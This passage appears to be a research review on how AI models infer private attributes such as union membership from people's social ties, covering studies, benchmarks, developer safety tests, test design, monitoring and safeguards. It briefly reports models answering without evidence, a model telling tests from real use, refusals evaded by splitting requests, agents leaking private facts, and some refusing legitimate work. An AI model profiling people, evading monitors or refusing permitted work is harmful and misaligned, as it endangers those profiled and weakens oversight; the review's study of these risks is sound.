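The 93% accuracy for gender was measured on invented people designed to be typical. GPT-4o was instructed to make each account's posts reflect its assigned gender, class and politics, which favors models that rely on stereotypes. Accuracy on gender was about 15 percentage points lower for real people, although their accounts contained far more evidence. All three models did about as well as chance on the invented accounts' politics, which had only two possible answers.

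The higher scores for real accounts are also hard to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues compare them with random guessing, and some answers were probably much more common than others. The "adult" group covered ages 25 to 64, and the median participant was 33. The researchers also merged lower-middle, middle and upper-middle class into one category. Someone who answered "adult" and "middle class" every time might have scored nearly as well as the models. The gender result is more convincing, since about 55% of the original participants were women.

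The survey answers were also several years old. A participant who was 22 in 2018 has since moved from the "youth" group to the "adult" group, so a correct guess about that person's current age group could count as an error.

The accuracy of o3 in inferring real people's socioeconomic status ranged from 18% to 65%, depending on the wording of the request and whether it contained a username or a link. An analyst could therefore get a different label for the same person by rephrasing the question.

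Some errors were also one-sided, which average accuracy doesn't show. Llama never classified an invented account as female and never correctly identified the politics of a conservative account. It scored 52% on politics, but a model that called everyone liberal would score the same if 52% of the accounts were liberal. The two OpenAI models were less accurate about the age and socioeconomic status of invented women than of invented men, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

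Most of these differences disappeared with the real accounts, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign of possible bias against people who post little. That is plausible, because a model with few posts has to rely more on a name or a photograph. But the two datasets also differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare active and inactive people within either one. Among real users, GPT-4o was still significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates.

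The models could have reduced these errors by declining to answer, but they answered even for suspended accounts, where only a name and picture were visible. Another model, Mistral, also gave answers, and most were wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain one, it replied that it couldn't analyse individual Twitter accounts.

### Who is easier to guess?

A method with mediocre average accuracy can be much more accurate for some groups. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, studied this with models trained on tables of personal records. Suppose a company trains a model to predict whether someone has a high income. An attacker knows a man's job, age and income, but not whether he is married. The attacker submits the man's record twice, once as married and once as single, and generally guesses whichever status leads the model to predict his real income with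 more confidence.

This works only to the extent that marriage and income are correlated in the training data, which can vary between groups. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, the correlation between the hidden attribute and income ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 across occupations.

Kabir and colleagues found a way to identify the more exposed groups without knowing any of the true answers. Roughly speaking, they measured how much the model's confidence changed when they switched the hidden attribute, and how much that change differed between people with high and low incomes. They then combined occupation, type of employment, race and sex to select the most exposed tenth of the records.

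On the Adult dataset, the attack was right for 70% of all records and 87% of the most exposed tenth. Its error rate for that tenth was therefore 13%, less than half the overall rate of 30%. The attack must have been right for about 68% of the other records, so the overall figure is close to the accuracy for most people but seriously understates the risk to the most exposed.

The researchers also tested larger census and hospital datasets but set the differences between groups themselves, so those tests show how the attack exploits inequality but don't measure how much inequality exists. None of the three datasets contained friendships.

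Ties can also expose some groups more than others and concentrate the errors on certain people. Suppose 100,000 of the non-members in the invented region live or work mainly among members of the banned group. If the method flags half of them, they account for 50,000 of the 95,000 false positives. The other 45,000 are spread among the remaining 850,000 non-members, about 5% of whom are wrongly flagged. The average false positive rate is still 10%, but a non-member with many ties to the group is more than nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one without them. The method is also more likely to miss members whose friends are mostly outside the group.

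### Is it only imputation?

Statisticians have long filled gaps in surveys through imputation, which means estimating missing answers from the ones they have. People don't usually call this an attack. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attacks on trained models, like the one Kabir and colleagues used, reveal anything that imputation doesn't.

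An imputer guesses a person's missing attribute by choosing its most probable value given other facts about them. An attacker can also query a model whose training data included that person's record. If both guess equally well, the attacker has learned nothing specific to that record from the model, and leaving the record out of the training data would not have protected the person.

Jayaraman and Evans tested this on about 925,000 Texas hospital records and 1.7 million US census records. When the task was to infer whether a patient was Hispanic, always guessing the most common answer was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. The best existing type of attack reached 74% after the researchers added imputation to it. Three other attacks, including the one that Kabir and colleagues later built on, did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

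Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attacker can pick out a few people with confidence, so the researchers also looked at the 100 patients, out of 10,000, whom each method considered most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of these 100 guesses that were right, depending on how many other patients' records the attacker already had. Both attacks in the table also use imputation.

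| Other records available | Imputation alone | Attack using the model's answers | Attack using the model's internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

When an attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference. With 50 records, imputation did no better than guessing, but an attacker who could see inside the model was right half the time, having learned about the population from the model. Jayaraman and Evans argue that this can still be a privacy risk, because knowing more about a population allows more accurate guesses about individuals, including people who weren't in the training data.

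Kabir and colleagues add that imputation looks strong partly because researchers test it on ideal data. In the Adult dataset, 52% of people had the hidden attribute. When the researchers gave the imputer records in which only 10% or 20% of people had the attribute, its accuracy fell below that of the attacks, no matter how many records it received. A realistic attacker's data would rarely match the target group exactly.

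Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) studied the same question for network data in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*. They compared an attacker who could query a trained graph neural network with one who only filled in missing values from neighbours, much as label propagation does. Access to the model generally added little. The main exception was when the attacker already knew half of the sensitive values. In that case, querying the model improved results by up to 21% on a network of research papers.

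For yes-or-no attributes, Olatunji and colleagues found that knowing the real network helped only on the Facebook dataset. On the others, which covered credit customers and research papers, an artificial network that linked similar records worked at least as well. Facebook was the only friendship network in that part of the study, so the result fits the idea that friendships contain information that a person's other attributes don't, but it comes from only one dataset.

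The imputation objection is therefore strong against a claim that a model has leaked something about Rosa in particular, but much weaker against the claim that her friends reveal something about her. Estimating a missing attribute from a person's connections is imputation, and the estimate can expose Rosa even if no model has seen her record.

The objection does suggest a stricter test of how much ties add. If 30% of people with Rosa's job and shift belong to the union, an estimate of 33% from her friends adds little, even though only 10% of the silent staff are members. Researchers should compare predictions from ties with predictions from age, job and location, but many compare them only with the base rate or with chance. Backstrom and Kleinberg made the stricter comparison when predicting whether someone had a partner, and a few basic facts about the person predicted this better than the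 network did.

The objection doesn't apply if an agent finds Rosa's name on a list of delegates, since that isn't an estimate.

### The harm from a false inference

A false inference can harm someone as much as a true one, because other people act on what they believe. Olatunji and colleagues give the example of an insurer that raises a client's premium after learning that the client has a disease. A healthy client whom the insurer wrongly believed to have the disease would pay the same increase. In the invented region, a government that detained everyone on the original list would detain more than twice as many non-members as members.

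A true inference also takes away a person's choice about whom to tell, while a false one can force them to reveal other private information. A woman whose employer wrongly believes she is pregnant may have to discuss her health to correct the mistake. Someone the government wrongly links to a banned religion may be unable to prove that they don't belong to it.

False labels can also spread through a network. Suppose two of Nora's ten friends are openly members of the church, which puts the probability that she is a member at 23%. If software wrongly labels a third friend as a member and stores the guess as a stated fact, the same calculation gives 65% for Nora. If the software then labels her a member too, the estimates for her friends will rise.

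## How could this ability be tested before and after release?

Before releasing a model, a company needs to test separately whether it can infer private attributes from people's ties, whether it will do so when asked, and whether it does so unasked. A model might be able to infer from Rosa's ties that she belongs to the union, but refuse when the warehouse owner asks. It might also mention her likely membership when the owner only wanted help with a shift rota. GPT-5, for example, could match most of the records in InferLink when asked, but seldom did so during other work.

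A model that declines every question about Rosa scores zero on an accuracy test, but it may still be able to infer the answers, and someone may later find a wording that it doesn't refuse. Developers already deal with this problem in other fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published with the model, describes biological-weapons tests on several versions of the model, including one without its safeguards. Anthropic reported the highest score from any version as an estimate of what the model could do.

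### A test of ability with invented people

SynthPAI, the set of invented Reddit-style comments on which researchers compared AutoProfiler and GraphProfiler, is a test of ability. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built it because privacy law and ethics make it hard to publish real people's comments with their private attributes attached. They worked in three steps:

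1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with eight attributes and a writing style.
2. Language models played these people in 103 forum threads. Their instructions were to write comments that reflected the profile without stating the attributes outright.
3. GPT-4 marked what each of the 7,823 comments gave away. The researchers then reviewed every comment by hand and rated the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5.

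Forty people who judged individual comments could tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real Reddit comments only 51.9% of the time. Eighteen language models were about 10% less accurate at inferring personal attributes from the synthetic comments than from the real comments that Staab and colleagues had used, but the models ranked in the same order. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 76%. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the invented people don't do.

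SynthPAI is less realistic as a record of a whole person. Its average user wrote 26 comments of about 106 characters each, and Du and colleagues point out that real Reddit users write more and longer posts. The answer key contains only 1,110 of a possible 2,400 attributes, because the researchers kept only those that a human reader could infer correctly from the comments. The test therefore can't measure how often a model makes up an answer when the text reveals nothing. It is also becoming too easy for strong methods, which makes them hard to tell apart. The three that Khan and colleagues compared had almost the same score.

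SynthPAI has no friend lists. Its threads record who replied to whom, but the software chose which comment to answer mainly by the comment's depth in the thread and whether the user had already joined that exchange, so replies have no built-in tendency to connect similar people. The invented users chose which threads to join based on their profiles, so taking part in the same thread might be weakly informative, like belonging to the same group.

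### A test of agents that already know

*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tests whether agents reveal private facts that they know from the start. It includes more than 300 scenarios in which agents manage different parts of people's lives, such as health, money and friendships. In one, a fictional woman named Sarah is having chemotherapy, and her friends want to plan a hike. Her health agent has to tell her social agent enough to choose a suitable route. If the social agent suggests a short, shaded trail, it reveals nothing. Mentioning medical reasons counts as a partial leak, and mentioning chemotherapy counts as a full one.

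The leakage rate is the number of private facts that leak partly or fully, divided by the number that should have stayed private. Wang and Jiang tested eight models without giving them any privacy instructions.

| Situation | Leakage rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One user's own agents work together | 40–67% |
| An agent talks to another person for its user | 21–30% |
| Two users' agents talk to each other | 14–29% |
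| Agents take part in a group chat | 16–30% |
| Agents compete for their users | 8–10% |

Detailed privacy instructions reduced leakage from 36% to 32% in scenarios with two parties, but increased it from 11% to 13% in those with more. Full leaks became much rarer, while partial leaks increased. The instructions gave agents vague phrases to use instead of a diagnosis, and some agents used these phrases where they would otherwise not have mentioned the subject.

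Some scenarios include a map of who knows whom, but only to set permissions. A label on each tie, such as "close" or "acquaintance", determines what an agent may tell that person. The models followed these rules almost perfectly, but no agent had to infer a user's illness or politics from the user's friends.

The benchmark comes closest to attribute inference in what Wang and Jiang call implicit disclosure, where several harmless facts together reveal a private one. Implicit disclosure remained common even with the fullest instructions. But another language model judged what a reader could infer, and nobody measured how often a reader would guess correctly.

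The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) also tested leakage, in 12 routine tasks such as onboarding a new employee. They suggest that agents may fail because they don't understand how sensitive some data are or who the audience is. Like AgentSocialBench, their test mainly measures whether agents protect information they already have, which matters to Rosa if her own agent knows about the union. It reveals little about what an employer's agent could infer if it started out knowing only who her friends are.

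### What developers test themselves

Anthropic tests whether its models will help with tracking and surveillance. Its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over a long conversation. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

In one such test, Claude Sonnet 5 drew up a set of categories for profiling people but refused to sort social media posts into them. Anthropic describes this as a clearer distinction between creating a general framework and applying it to real people. Some risk remains, because someone could use another model to sort posts into those categories.

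Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model did worse on tracking and surveillance than the earlier Mythos 5 in tests without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. Those instructions generally improved results. Across several subjects, reviewers saw the model start to help before it had established what the user wanted, or relax a limit it had already set. Both behaviors matter for profiling because an early request may look harmless.

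A separate test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and covers activities including profiling dissidents and activists. Partial help counts as a failure.

Anthropic also checks for excessive caution. In the main test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without the website's instructions and 0.34% with them. These figures combine 16 subjects, so they don't show how the model would respond to a genealogist or a journalist checking a source.

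All of these tests measure whether the model is willing to comply. Neither system card lists an evaluation of how accurately the model can infer a person's private attributes. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it assesses risks including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it does not name profiling. Anthropic therefore treats profiling as something a model should refuse, but does not publish a measure of how well the model could do it.

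Willingness tests are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a model that refuses to profile an obviously invented dissident might still help profile a real one.

### A test that isolates ties

None of these tests measures how much a person's connections add to what a model can infer. An experiment could do so by giving the same model different evidence about the same people. Suppose 200 volunteers privately tell researchers whether they belong to a union, and 110 of them do. The model guesses each person's answer four times, with no memory of its earlier guesses:

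- from base rates alone, such as the share of members in each age group and occupation
- from base rates and the person's posts
- from base rates and the person's ties, including which friends are openly members
- from all of these together

The baseline is a network classifier, such as label propagation or a graph neural network, that uses the same ties as the agent. The table shows an invented result.

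| Evidence | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Base rates only | 110 |
| Text only | 120 |
| Ties only | 130 |
| Text and ties | 144 |
| Network classifier, ties only | 134 |

In this example, the language model does no better with ties alone than the older classifier. The new risk would come from its ability to combine ties with text. To check that, the researchers could also use a simple formula to combine the classifier's score with the guess from text. If this also gave about 144 correct answers, the language model would save labour but find nothing new in the ties.

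The increase from 120 to 144 could still be due to chance. Both totals cover the same people, so the researchers can check for which people the answers changed.

| | Right with text and ties | Wrong with text and ties | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from text only | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Wrong from text only | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| All | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Adding ties corrected 34 guesses and spoiled 10. The other 156 people provide no evidence about which method is better. If ties made no difference, each of the 44 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the gap between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √44, or about 6.6. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test:

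z = (34 − 10) / √(34 + 10) = 24 / √44 ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The improvement is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the ties had corrected 54 guesses and spoiled 30, the totals would be the same but z would be only 2.6, so a study that reports only the totals leaves out the counts needed to calculate z.

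The calculation assumes that the 200 people are independent pieces of evidence. If half of them worked in one warehouse, a single well-connected union member could account for many of the gains. The volunteers should therefore come from many places.

A longer description might also change the model's answers regardless of what it contains. To check for this, the researchers could repeat the test after replacing each person's ties with those of a stranger who has the same number. Any benefit that came from the person's own ties should then disappear. They could also delete the most informative ties and have the model guess again, as Khan and colleagues did with posts.

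Posts often mention friends, so the text-only condition already includes some information about people's connections. Researchers could run this condition with and without those mentions to measure how much of the apparent skill with text comes from connections.

### What such a test should report

The 144 correct answers are less impressive given that guessing from base rates would get 110 right. The gain is 34 people, or 17 percentage points, compared with 5 points from text alone.

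Accounting for the base rate also changes the cost of each success. Suppose a guess from text costs $1 per person and a guess from text and ties costs $1.60. Adding ties then lowers the cost of each correct answer beyond the base rate from $20 to about $9.40. The cost per correct answer overall rises from $1.67 to $2.22, but both of those figures count the 110 correct answers that the base rate would have provided for almost nothing.

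For rare attributes, researchers should report precision at a fixed recall, such as 50%. Among 200 randomly chosen people, an attribute with a 4% base rate would apply to only about eight. The researchers could instead recruit 100 people with the attribute and 100 without it, then correct for the real base rate. If the method flags 50 of the first group and 5 of the second, its precision in the study is 91%. In the population, it would be

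(0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96) ≈ 29%

Tests should also allow the model to abstain. The results should show how often it does so and how accurate its remaining answers are, because models differ in this. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Testers should count refusals and technical failures separately, so that a failure to finish reading a long history, for example, isn't mistaken for caution.

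Researchers should report refusal rates separately for each purpose users give. They could submit the same request as a person checking their own exposure, a landlord, a journalist, an employer and someone who gives no reason. A large difference in refusal rates would show that the stated purpose affects the model's response, but also that a user could avoid a refusal by lying. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than another recent model, Opus 5.

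To test whether an agent infers private attributes without being asked, researchers need to give it ordinary tasks. For example, they could have it use volunteers' contact lists to plan the seating at a staff dinner, then check its notes and its answer for guesses about union membership or health. They should also check the quality of the seating plan, because Ko and colleagues found that a safety instruction reduced unrequested identification but also made agents refuse legitimate work.

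### Friends, invented networks and remembered answers

The 200 volunteers can consent for themselves, but their friends haven't consented. If each volunteer has 150 friends, the study could involve up to 30,000 other people. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) notes that a review board approved the Priva-See study, but approval for a study of phone owners doesn't give their friends a choice.

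Asking every friend for consent would be fairer but would change what the test measures. If 60% of people agree, someone with ten friends has a 0.6% chance that all ten do. Researchers would therefore usually have to work with partial lists, and friends who agree are probably more open about themselves. Researchers could replace friends' names with codes, but the pattern of ties might still identify people. Giving the model only totals, such as "three of ten friends are openly members", would protect friends better but prevent the model from using friends of friends.

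An invented network avoids the consent problem, but its designers decide how much people's connections reveal. If they make 80% of friendships link people with the same politics, a good model will find that pattern, but its score won't show how common the pattern is in real life. Using the SynthPAI profiles would have the same problem, because someone would have to add a rule to generate any friendships.

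Invented networks are still useful for checking the method. Researchers could vary homophily and monophily separately, as Altenburger and Ugander did, and see which patterns an agent can use. They should also include a network with random ties, where seeing the ties should not make an agent more confident.

Either kind of test can be unreliable if the model's training data included the answers. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of its answers. Training data may also include public pages about real volunteers. Researchers can first ask the model about each volunteer by name, without supplying any posts or ties, and separately analyse anyone it can already identify. They can also keep the answers offline and use posts written after the model's training cutoff, which is June 2026 for Mythos 5.1.

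An agent with web access could still find the answers during the test. Blocking web access prevents this but also removes part of the agent's ability. Paleka and colleagues report that their agent went beyond web search, such as by inferring time zones from the times when people saved changes to code. A test with a fixed set of documents is therefore better for isolating what an agent infers from ties, while an open-web test is better for estimating what a determined user could achieve.

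### What monitoring could see after release

After release, a company can look at how people use its model, but a user profiling Rosa may send only requests that seem harmless. The user might ask for a summary of a club newsletter in one request and a comparison of two lists of names in another, without mentioning the union or explaining their interest in her.

Outside testers tried a similar approach to get cyberattacks from Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, they asked for generic pieces of work without revealing the target or the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model, which in three cases assembled the attack from what Fable 5.1 had written. Profiling would probably be easier to divide up, since most of its steps are ordinary reading and searching.

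A monitor that examines many requests together could detect patterns that single requests don't show. The same uncommon name might recur in otherwise unrelated conversations, or one account might repeat the same steps for hundreds of names. Repeated guesses about strangers' religion or health in the answers can also be a sign of profiling. Mass profiling should be easier to notice than a stalker's interest in one former partner, because it leaves a more regular pattern.

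Recruiters, genealogists and charities researching donors can leave patterns similar to those of people secretly compiling profiles. Suppose a company has a million users, 100 of whom are secret profilers, and its monitor flags 90% of the profilers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 profilers and about 1,000 other people, so only about 8% of the flagged users would be profilers. Checking them all for half an hour each would take about 545 hours. A company could manage that, but it shouldn't close accounts automatically based on a flag alone.

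Monitoring requires records of what people asked. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a data sheet on OpenAI's model, the company keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. If a user asks one question about Rosa each week for ten weeks, the 30-day logs never contain more than five of those questions. Longer storage would reveal more of the pattern, but it would also create a sensitive record of who is interested in whom.

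Unrequested inference may be easier to monitor, because a monitor can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did in a single task. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour. A system like this could catch an agent that names an anonymous reviewer during a sales analysis, but only if the system's designers count that as misbehaviour.

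A company can see only the work a user does with its own models. If someone uses one company's model to collect Rosa's connections and another's to interpret them, each company sees only half of the pattern. No company sees any of it when someone runs a model on their own computer.

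## Which safeguards limit the inference?

An AI company's monitoring starts when someone asks a model about Rosa. By then, her friends have posted about her, a platform has shown strangers who those friends are, and her employer may have published a map of who phones whom. Rosa, the platform and the employer can each act earlier, but most of what they can do makes connections harder to find and does much less to stop someone drawing conclusions from those that remain visible.

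### What individuals can do

Rosa can hide her friend list, but that gives her little protection while her friends leave theirs public. She can remove the tie itself by leaving a group or unfollowing an account, but then she loses whatever she joined or followed it for.

Deleting a post doesn't always remove what it revealed. Chen and colleagues note that archives and mirror sites keep old versions of pages, and they describe AI search tools that still displayed details from deleted posts, including phone numbers. People also can't delete much of the material about them because others published it. When Chen and colleagues ran their profiling agent on 30 volunteers from varied occupations, it found about 68 facts per person on about nine pages. Three quarters of the volunteers found information published without their consent, and all of them considered it beyond their control.

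Some volunteers had more control than they thought. The agent's reports gave the source of each finding, and the researchers used the reports to help volunteers ask websites to remove pages. The original pages and their copies came down, although Chen and colleagues don't say how many requests failed. Removal works only when a page states the information. If someone infers Rosa's union membership from her ties to Malik and Ines, there is no page stating it that she could ask a website to remove.

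People can also rewrite posts to reveal less, if they can tell what the posts reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could tell. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer from them. Each comment gave away exactly one. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, well below chance.

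The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the participants' rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it had the same information. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. These two rates include only comments in which Rescriber detected personal details.

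Many failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. In one comment, a fictional taxi driver mentioned driving people around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggested the job. ChatGPT removed any mention of driving.

Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. They aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates in this sample are higher than those for rewrites in general. The last column roughly corrects for that, assuming an even split. Some rewrites used more than one strategy.

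| Strategy | Rewrites | Successful in the sample | Rough estimate for all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% | 49% |
| Replacing a detail with something more general | 24 | 67% | 43% |
| Leaving details out | 41 | 63% | 40% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% | 35% |
| Rewording | 74 | 37% | 18% |

The samples are too small to rank the first four strategies, but rewording, the most popular strategy, was clearly the worst. Successful rewrites changed the original meaning more than unsuccessful ones did, though usually not by much.

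The participants had an easier task than Rosa would. They knew which attribute to protect and had only one comment to fix. If Rosa has written ten comments that each reveal her occupation, and each rewrite independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 0.1%. The participants' comments also came without friend lists. Changing "lunch with Ines" to "lunch with a colleague" removes the connection from Rosa's text, but it remains in Ines's posts and in both women's phones.

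Another idea is to plant text on a page to disrupt an agent that reads it. Chen and colleagues tested planted instructions and invented facts, separately and together, against four models. At best, this disrupted 0.23% of attempts.

People who write under a pseudonym are probably safer if they share fewer details about themselves. Lermen and colleagues suggest they ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because each city, job or conference they mention reduces the number of people they could be. But someone who joined a forum to talk about their work may not be able to do so if they follow this advice.

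### What platforms can do

A platform can decide whether a friendship stays visible when only one of the two people hides it. Suppose a share p of users hide their friend lists, independently of what their friends do. If the platform still shows the friendship on the other person's list, strangers can see it unless both people hide it, so the visible share of friendships is 1 − p². If the platform removes the friendship from both lists when either person hides it, the visible share is (1 − p)².

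| Users who hide their lists | Visible if both must hide the tie | Visible if either can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 4% |

The second rule protects far more ties, but it gives people less control over their own lists. Malik couldn't publicly show that he is friends with Rosa if she objected. Under either rule, the platform still has every tie.

Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure. They recommend that platforms detect automated copying, restrict bulk exports, and limit how fast anyone can request user data, but they didn't test any of these measures.

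Rate limits protect best against the older methods, label propagation and friends-of-friends, which need a large part of the network, and against agents that investigate many people. If a platform lets each account open 500 profiles a day, copying the friend lists of a million users through one account would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The same limit would hardly affect an agent that investigates one person. Chen and colleagues' agent found its facts on about nine pages per volunteer, and an agent that reads several sites may open only two or three pages on each.

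They also obstruct people who study platforms. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer could study Friendster only because the Internet Archive had copied its public profiles.

Limiting outsiders doesn't protect users if the platform's own AI assistant answers questions about them. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large platforms that had added language model features. Half of the platforms said explicitly that they used what people published for language model inference. The researchers also reported the problem of deleted posts to the platforms concerned. Some didn't reply, two asked for details, and one indicated that it planned to address the problem.

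For someone like Omar, who never joined the platform, the most important setting is the address book permission on his friends' phones. Five of his 20 friends use the platform. If each of them has a 40% chance of sharing an address book, the chance that the company gets Omar's number from at least one of them is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If a clearer permission screen cut the 40% to 10%, the chance would still be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

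A phone can also let people share selected contacts instead of the whole address book. That helps Omar only if his friends think to leave him out. A better default would be to pass on less about everyone. An app may need phone numbers to find a user's friends, but it doesn't need the note "Tinder" beside a name. The drawback of sharing less is that new users find fewer of their friends, which is the reason apps ask for contacts.

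Clubs, employers and universities also publish people's connections. Chen and colleagues suggest that these organizations remove hidden data from files, avoid linking a person's profiles without permission, and use initials where a full name isn't necessary. Of the 49 images their agent collected in one test, seven still contained hidden data, such as the camera model or a location. Kim, Song and colleagues, in *When LLMs Go Online*, suggest that website owners add instructions telling automated visitors not to access pages with personal details, and that AI companies make their models follow those instructions. Neither group tested whether its suggestions would reduce what an agent finds. The instructions work only on agents whose makers choose to respect them, and initials would not suit prizewinners, who generally want their full names in the newsletter.

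### Publishing a network

If an organisation wants to release a network for research but keep certain ties secret, deleting those ties is not enough, because the two people usually remain close in the rest of the network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in several networks in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*. In data from the music site Last.fm, two people with a hidden tie were on average 2.5 steps apart through visible ties, compared with 5.6 for people with no tie. If the warehouse deletes the tie between Rosa and Ines from its phone map, but both women still phone Malik and the same three colleagues, anyone who sees the map can guess that Rosa and Ines also phone each other.

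The publisher therefore has to alter other ties as well. Wu and colleagues do this by alternating between two programs. The first, a graph neural network, simulates an attacker. It is trained on the current version of the network to distinguish real ties from absent ones, and then predicts the hidden ties. The second program adds, removes or reweights ties to make those predictions less accurate, and the first is then retrained on the new version. The aim is to produce a network G′ that maximizes the attacker's error on the hidden ties while staying as close as possible to the original network G.

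Hiding sensitive ties conflicts with keeping the data useful, since every change that misleads an attacker also misleads a researcher. Wu and colleagues report that, on six datasets, their method balances the two aims better than earlier methods, which typically tried changes to a random selection of ties and kept the best ones. But the publisher has to know in advance which ties are sensitive.

Wu and colleagues used two tasks to check that the altered network was still useful. One was node classification, which means predicting a label for each point in the network. When the points are people and the label is private, node classification is a form of attribute inference. A network that passes both of their tests can therefore hide that Rosa knows Ines and still be useful for estimating whether Rosa belongs to the union.

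Differential privacy doesn't require a list of sensitive ties or a guess about the attacker. It limits how much any single tie can affect what the publisher releases. A randomised method M has this property for ties if, for any two networks G and G′ that differ by one tie, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(G) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(G′) ∈ S)

The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing the tie changes any output's probability by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.72. This also limits what a reader can learn about the tie. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Rosa phones Ines, or odds of 1 to 9. The release can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%.

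For a count, the publisher can do this by adding random noise. If the warehouse reports how many pairs of staff phone each other, adding or removing one tie changes the true count by one. Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is also one here, is enough to disguise that change. A true count of 640 might appear as 639 or 642, an error small enough for most readers to accept.

Releasing the whole network with the same protection is much more destructive. For each pair of people, a simple method called randomised response has a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73%, of reporting truthfully whether they have a tie. Otherwise, it reports the opposite. A network of 1,000 people with ten ties each has 5,000 ties and 494,500 pairs without one. The released version would contain about 3,700 real ties and 133,000 false ones.

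The guarantee also covers only one tie at a time. If Rosa has ten ties, removing all of them could change a probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ten separate counts released with ε = 1 could reveal as much about a single tie. The publisher can compensate by using ε = 0.1 for each count, but then the noise averages ten, which would obscure the figures for a small department.

Even with strong protection for every tie in the data, an analyst could estimate Nora's religion. Suppose a study of her town finds that church members have 50,000 friendships, a number that is already public, and that 10,000 of these (20%) are with people who are openly members. The study adds noise with ε = 1 to the 10,000 before releasing it, which changes the percentage by about 0.002 percentage points. A similar count for non-members shows that 4% of their friendships are with open members.

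An analyst now looks at Nora's ten friends on a social network and sees that three state their membership on their own profiles. As before, the probability that Nora is a member is 65% if the friends count as independent evidence. The probability would be the same if the study had left Nora out. Differential privacy guarantees that the published pattern barely depends on any one tie, which is easy to achieve for a general pattern about thousands of people. The guarantee doesn't cover Nora's visible friendships or what her friends say about themselves, because neither came from the protected data.

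### What AI providers refuse

AI companies can prohibit profiling in their terms, but the terms may differ for large customers. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Anthropic's contract for a pilot programme with the US military prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use", wording that excludes only what the law forbids.

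For ordinary users, most of the restrictions come from the model refusing requests. Chen and colleagues asked several assistants to profile 30 researchers who had consented. Without web access, refusal rates ranged from zero to 97% across the assistants. With web search, none refused. Of five products for longer research tasks, one refused every request and the other four refused none.

The refusals without web access protected very little, because at most 7% of the facts the assistants supplied from their training data alone were correct. With search, the best assistant got up to 92% right. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they asked models to impersonate people or write deceptive e-mails to them. In their tests, refusals varied widely between services and became rarer once the models had web tools.

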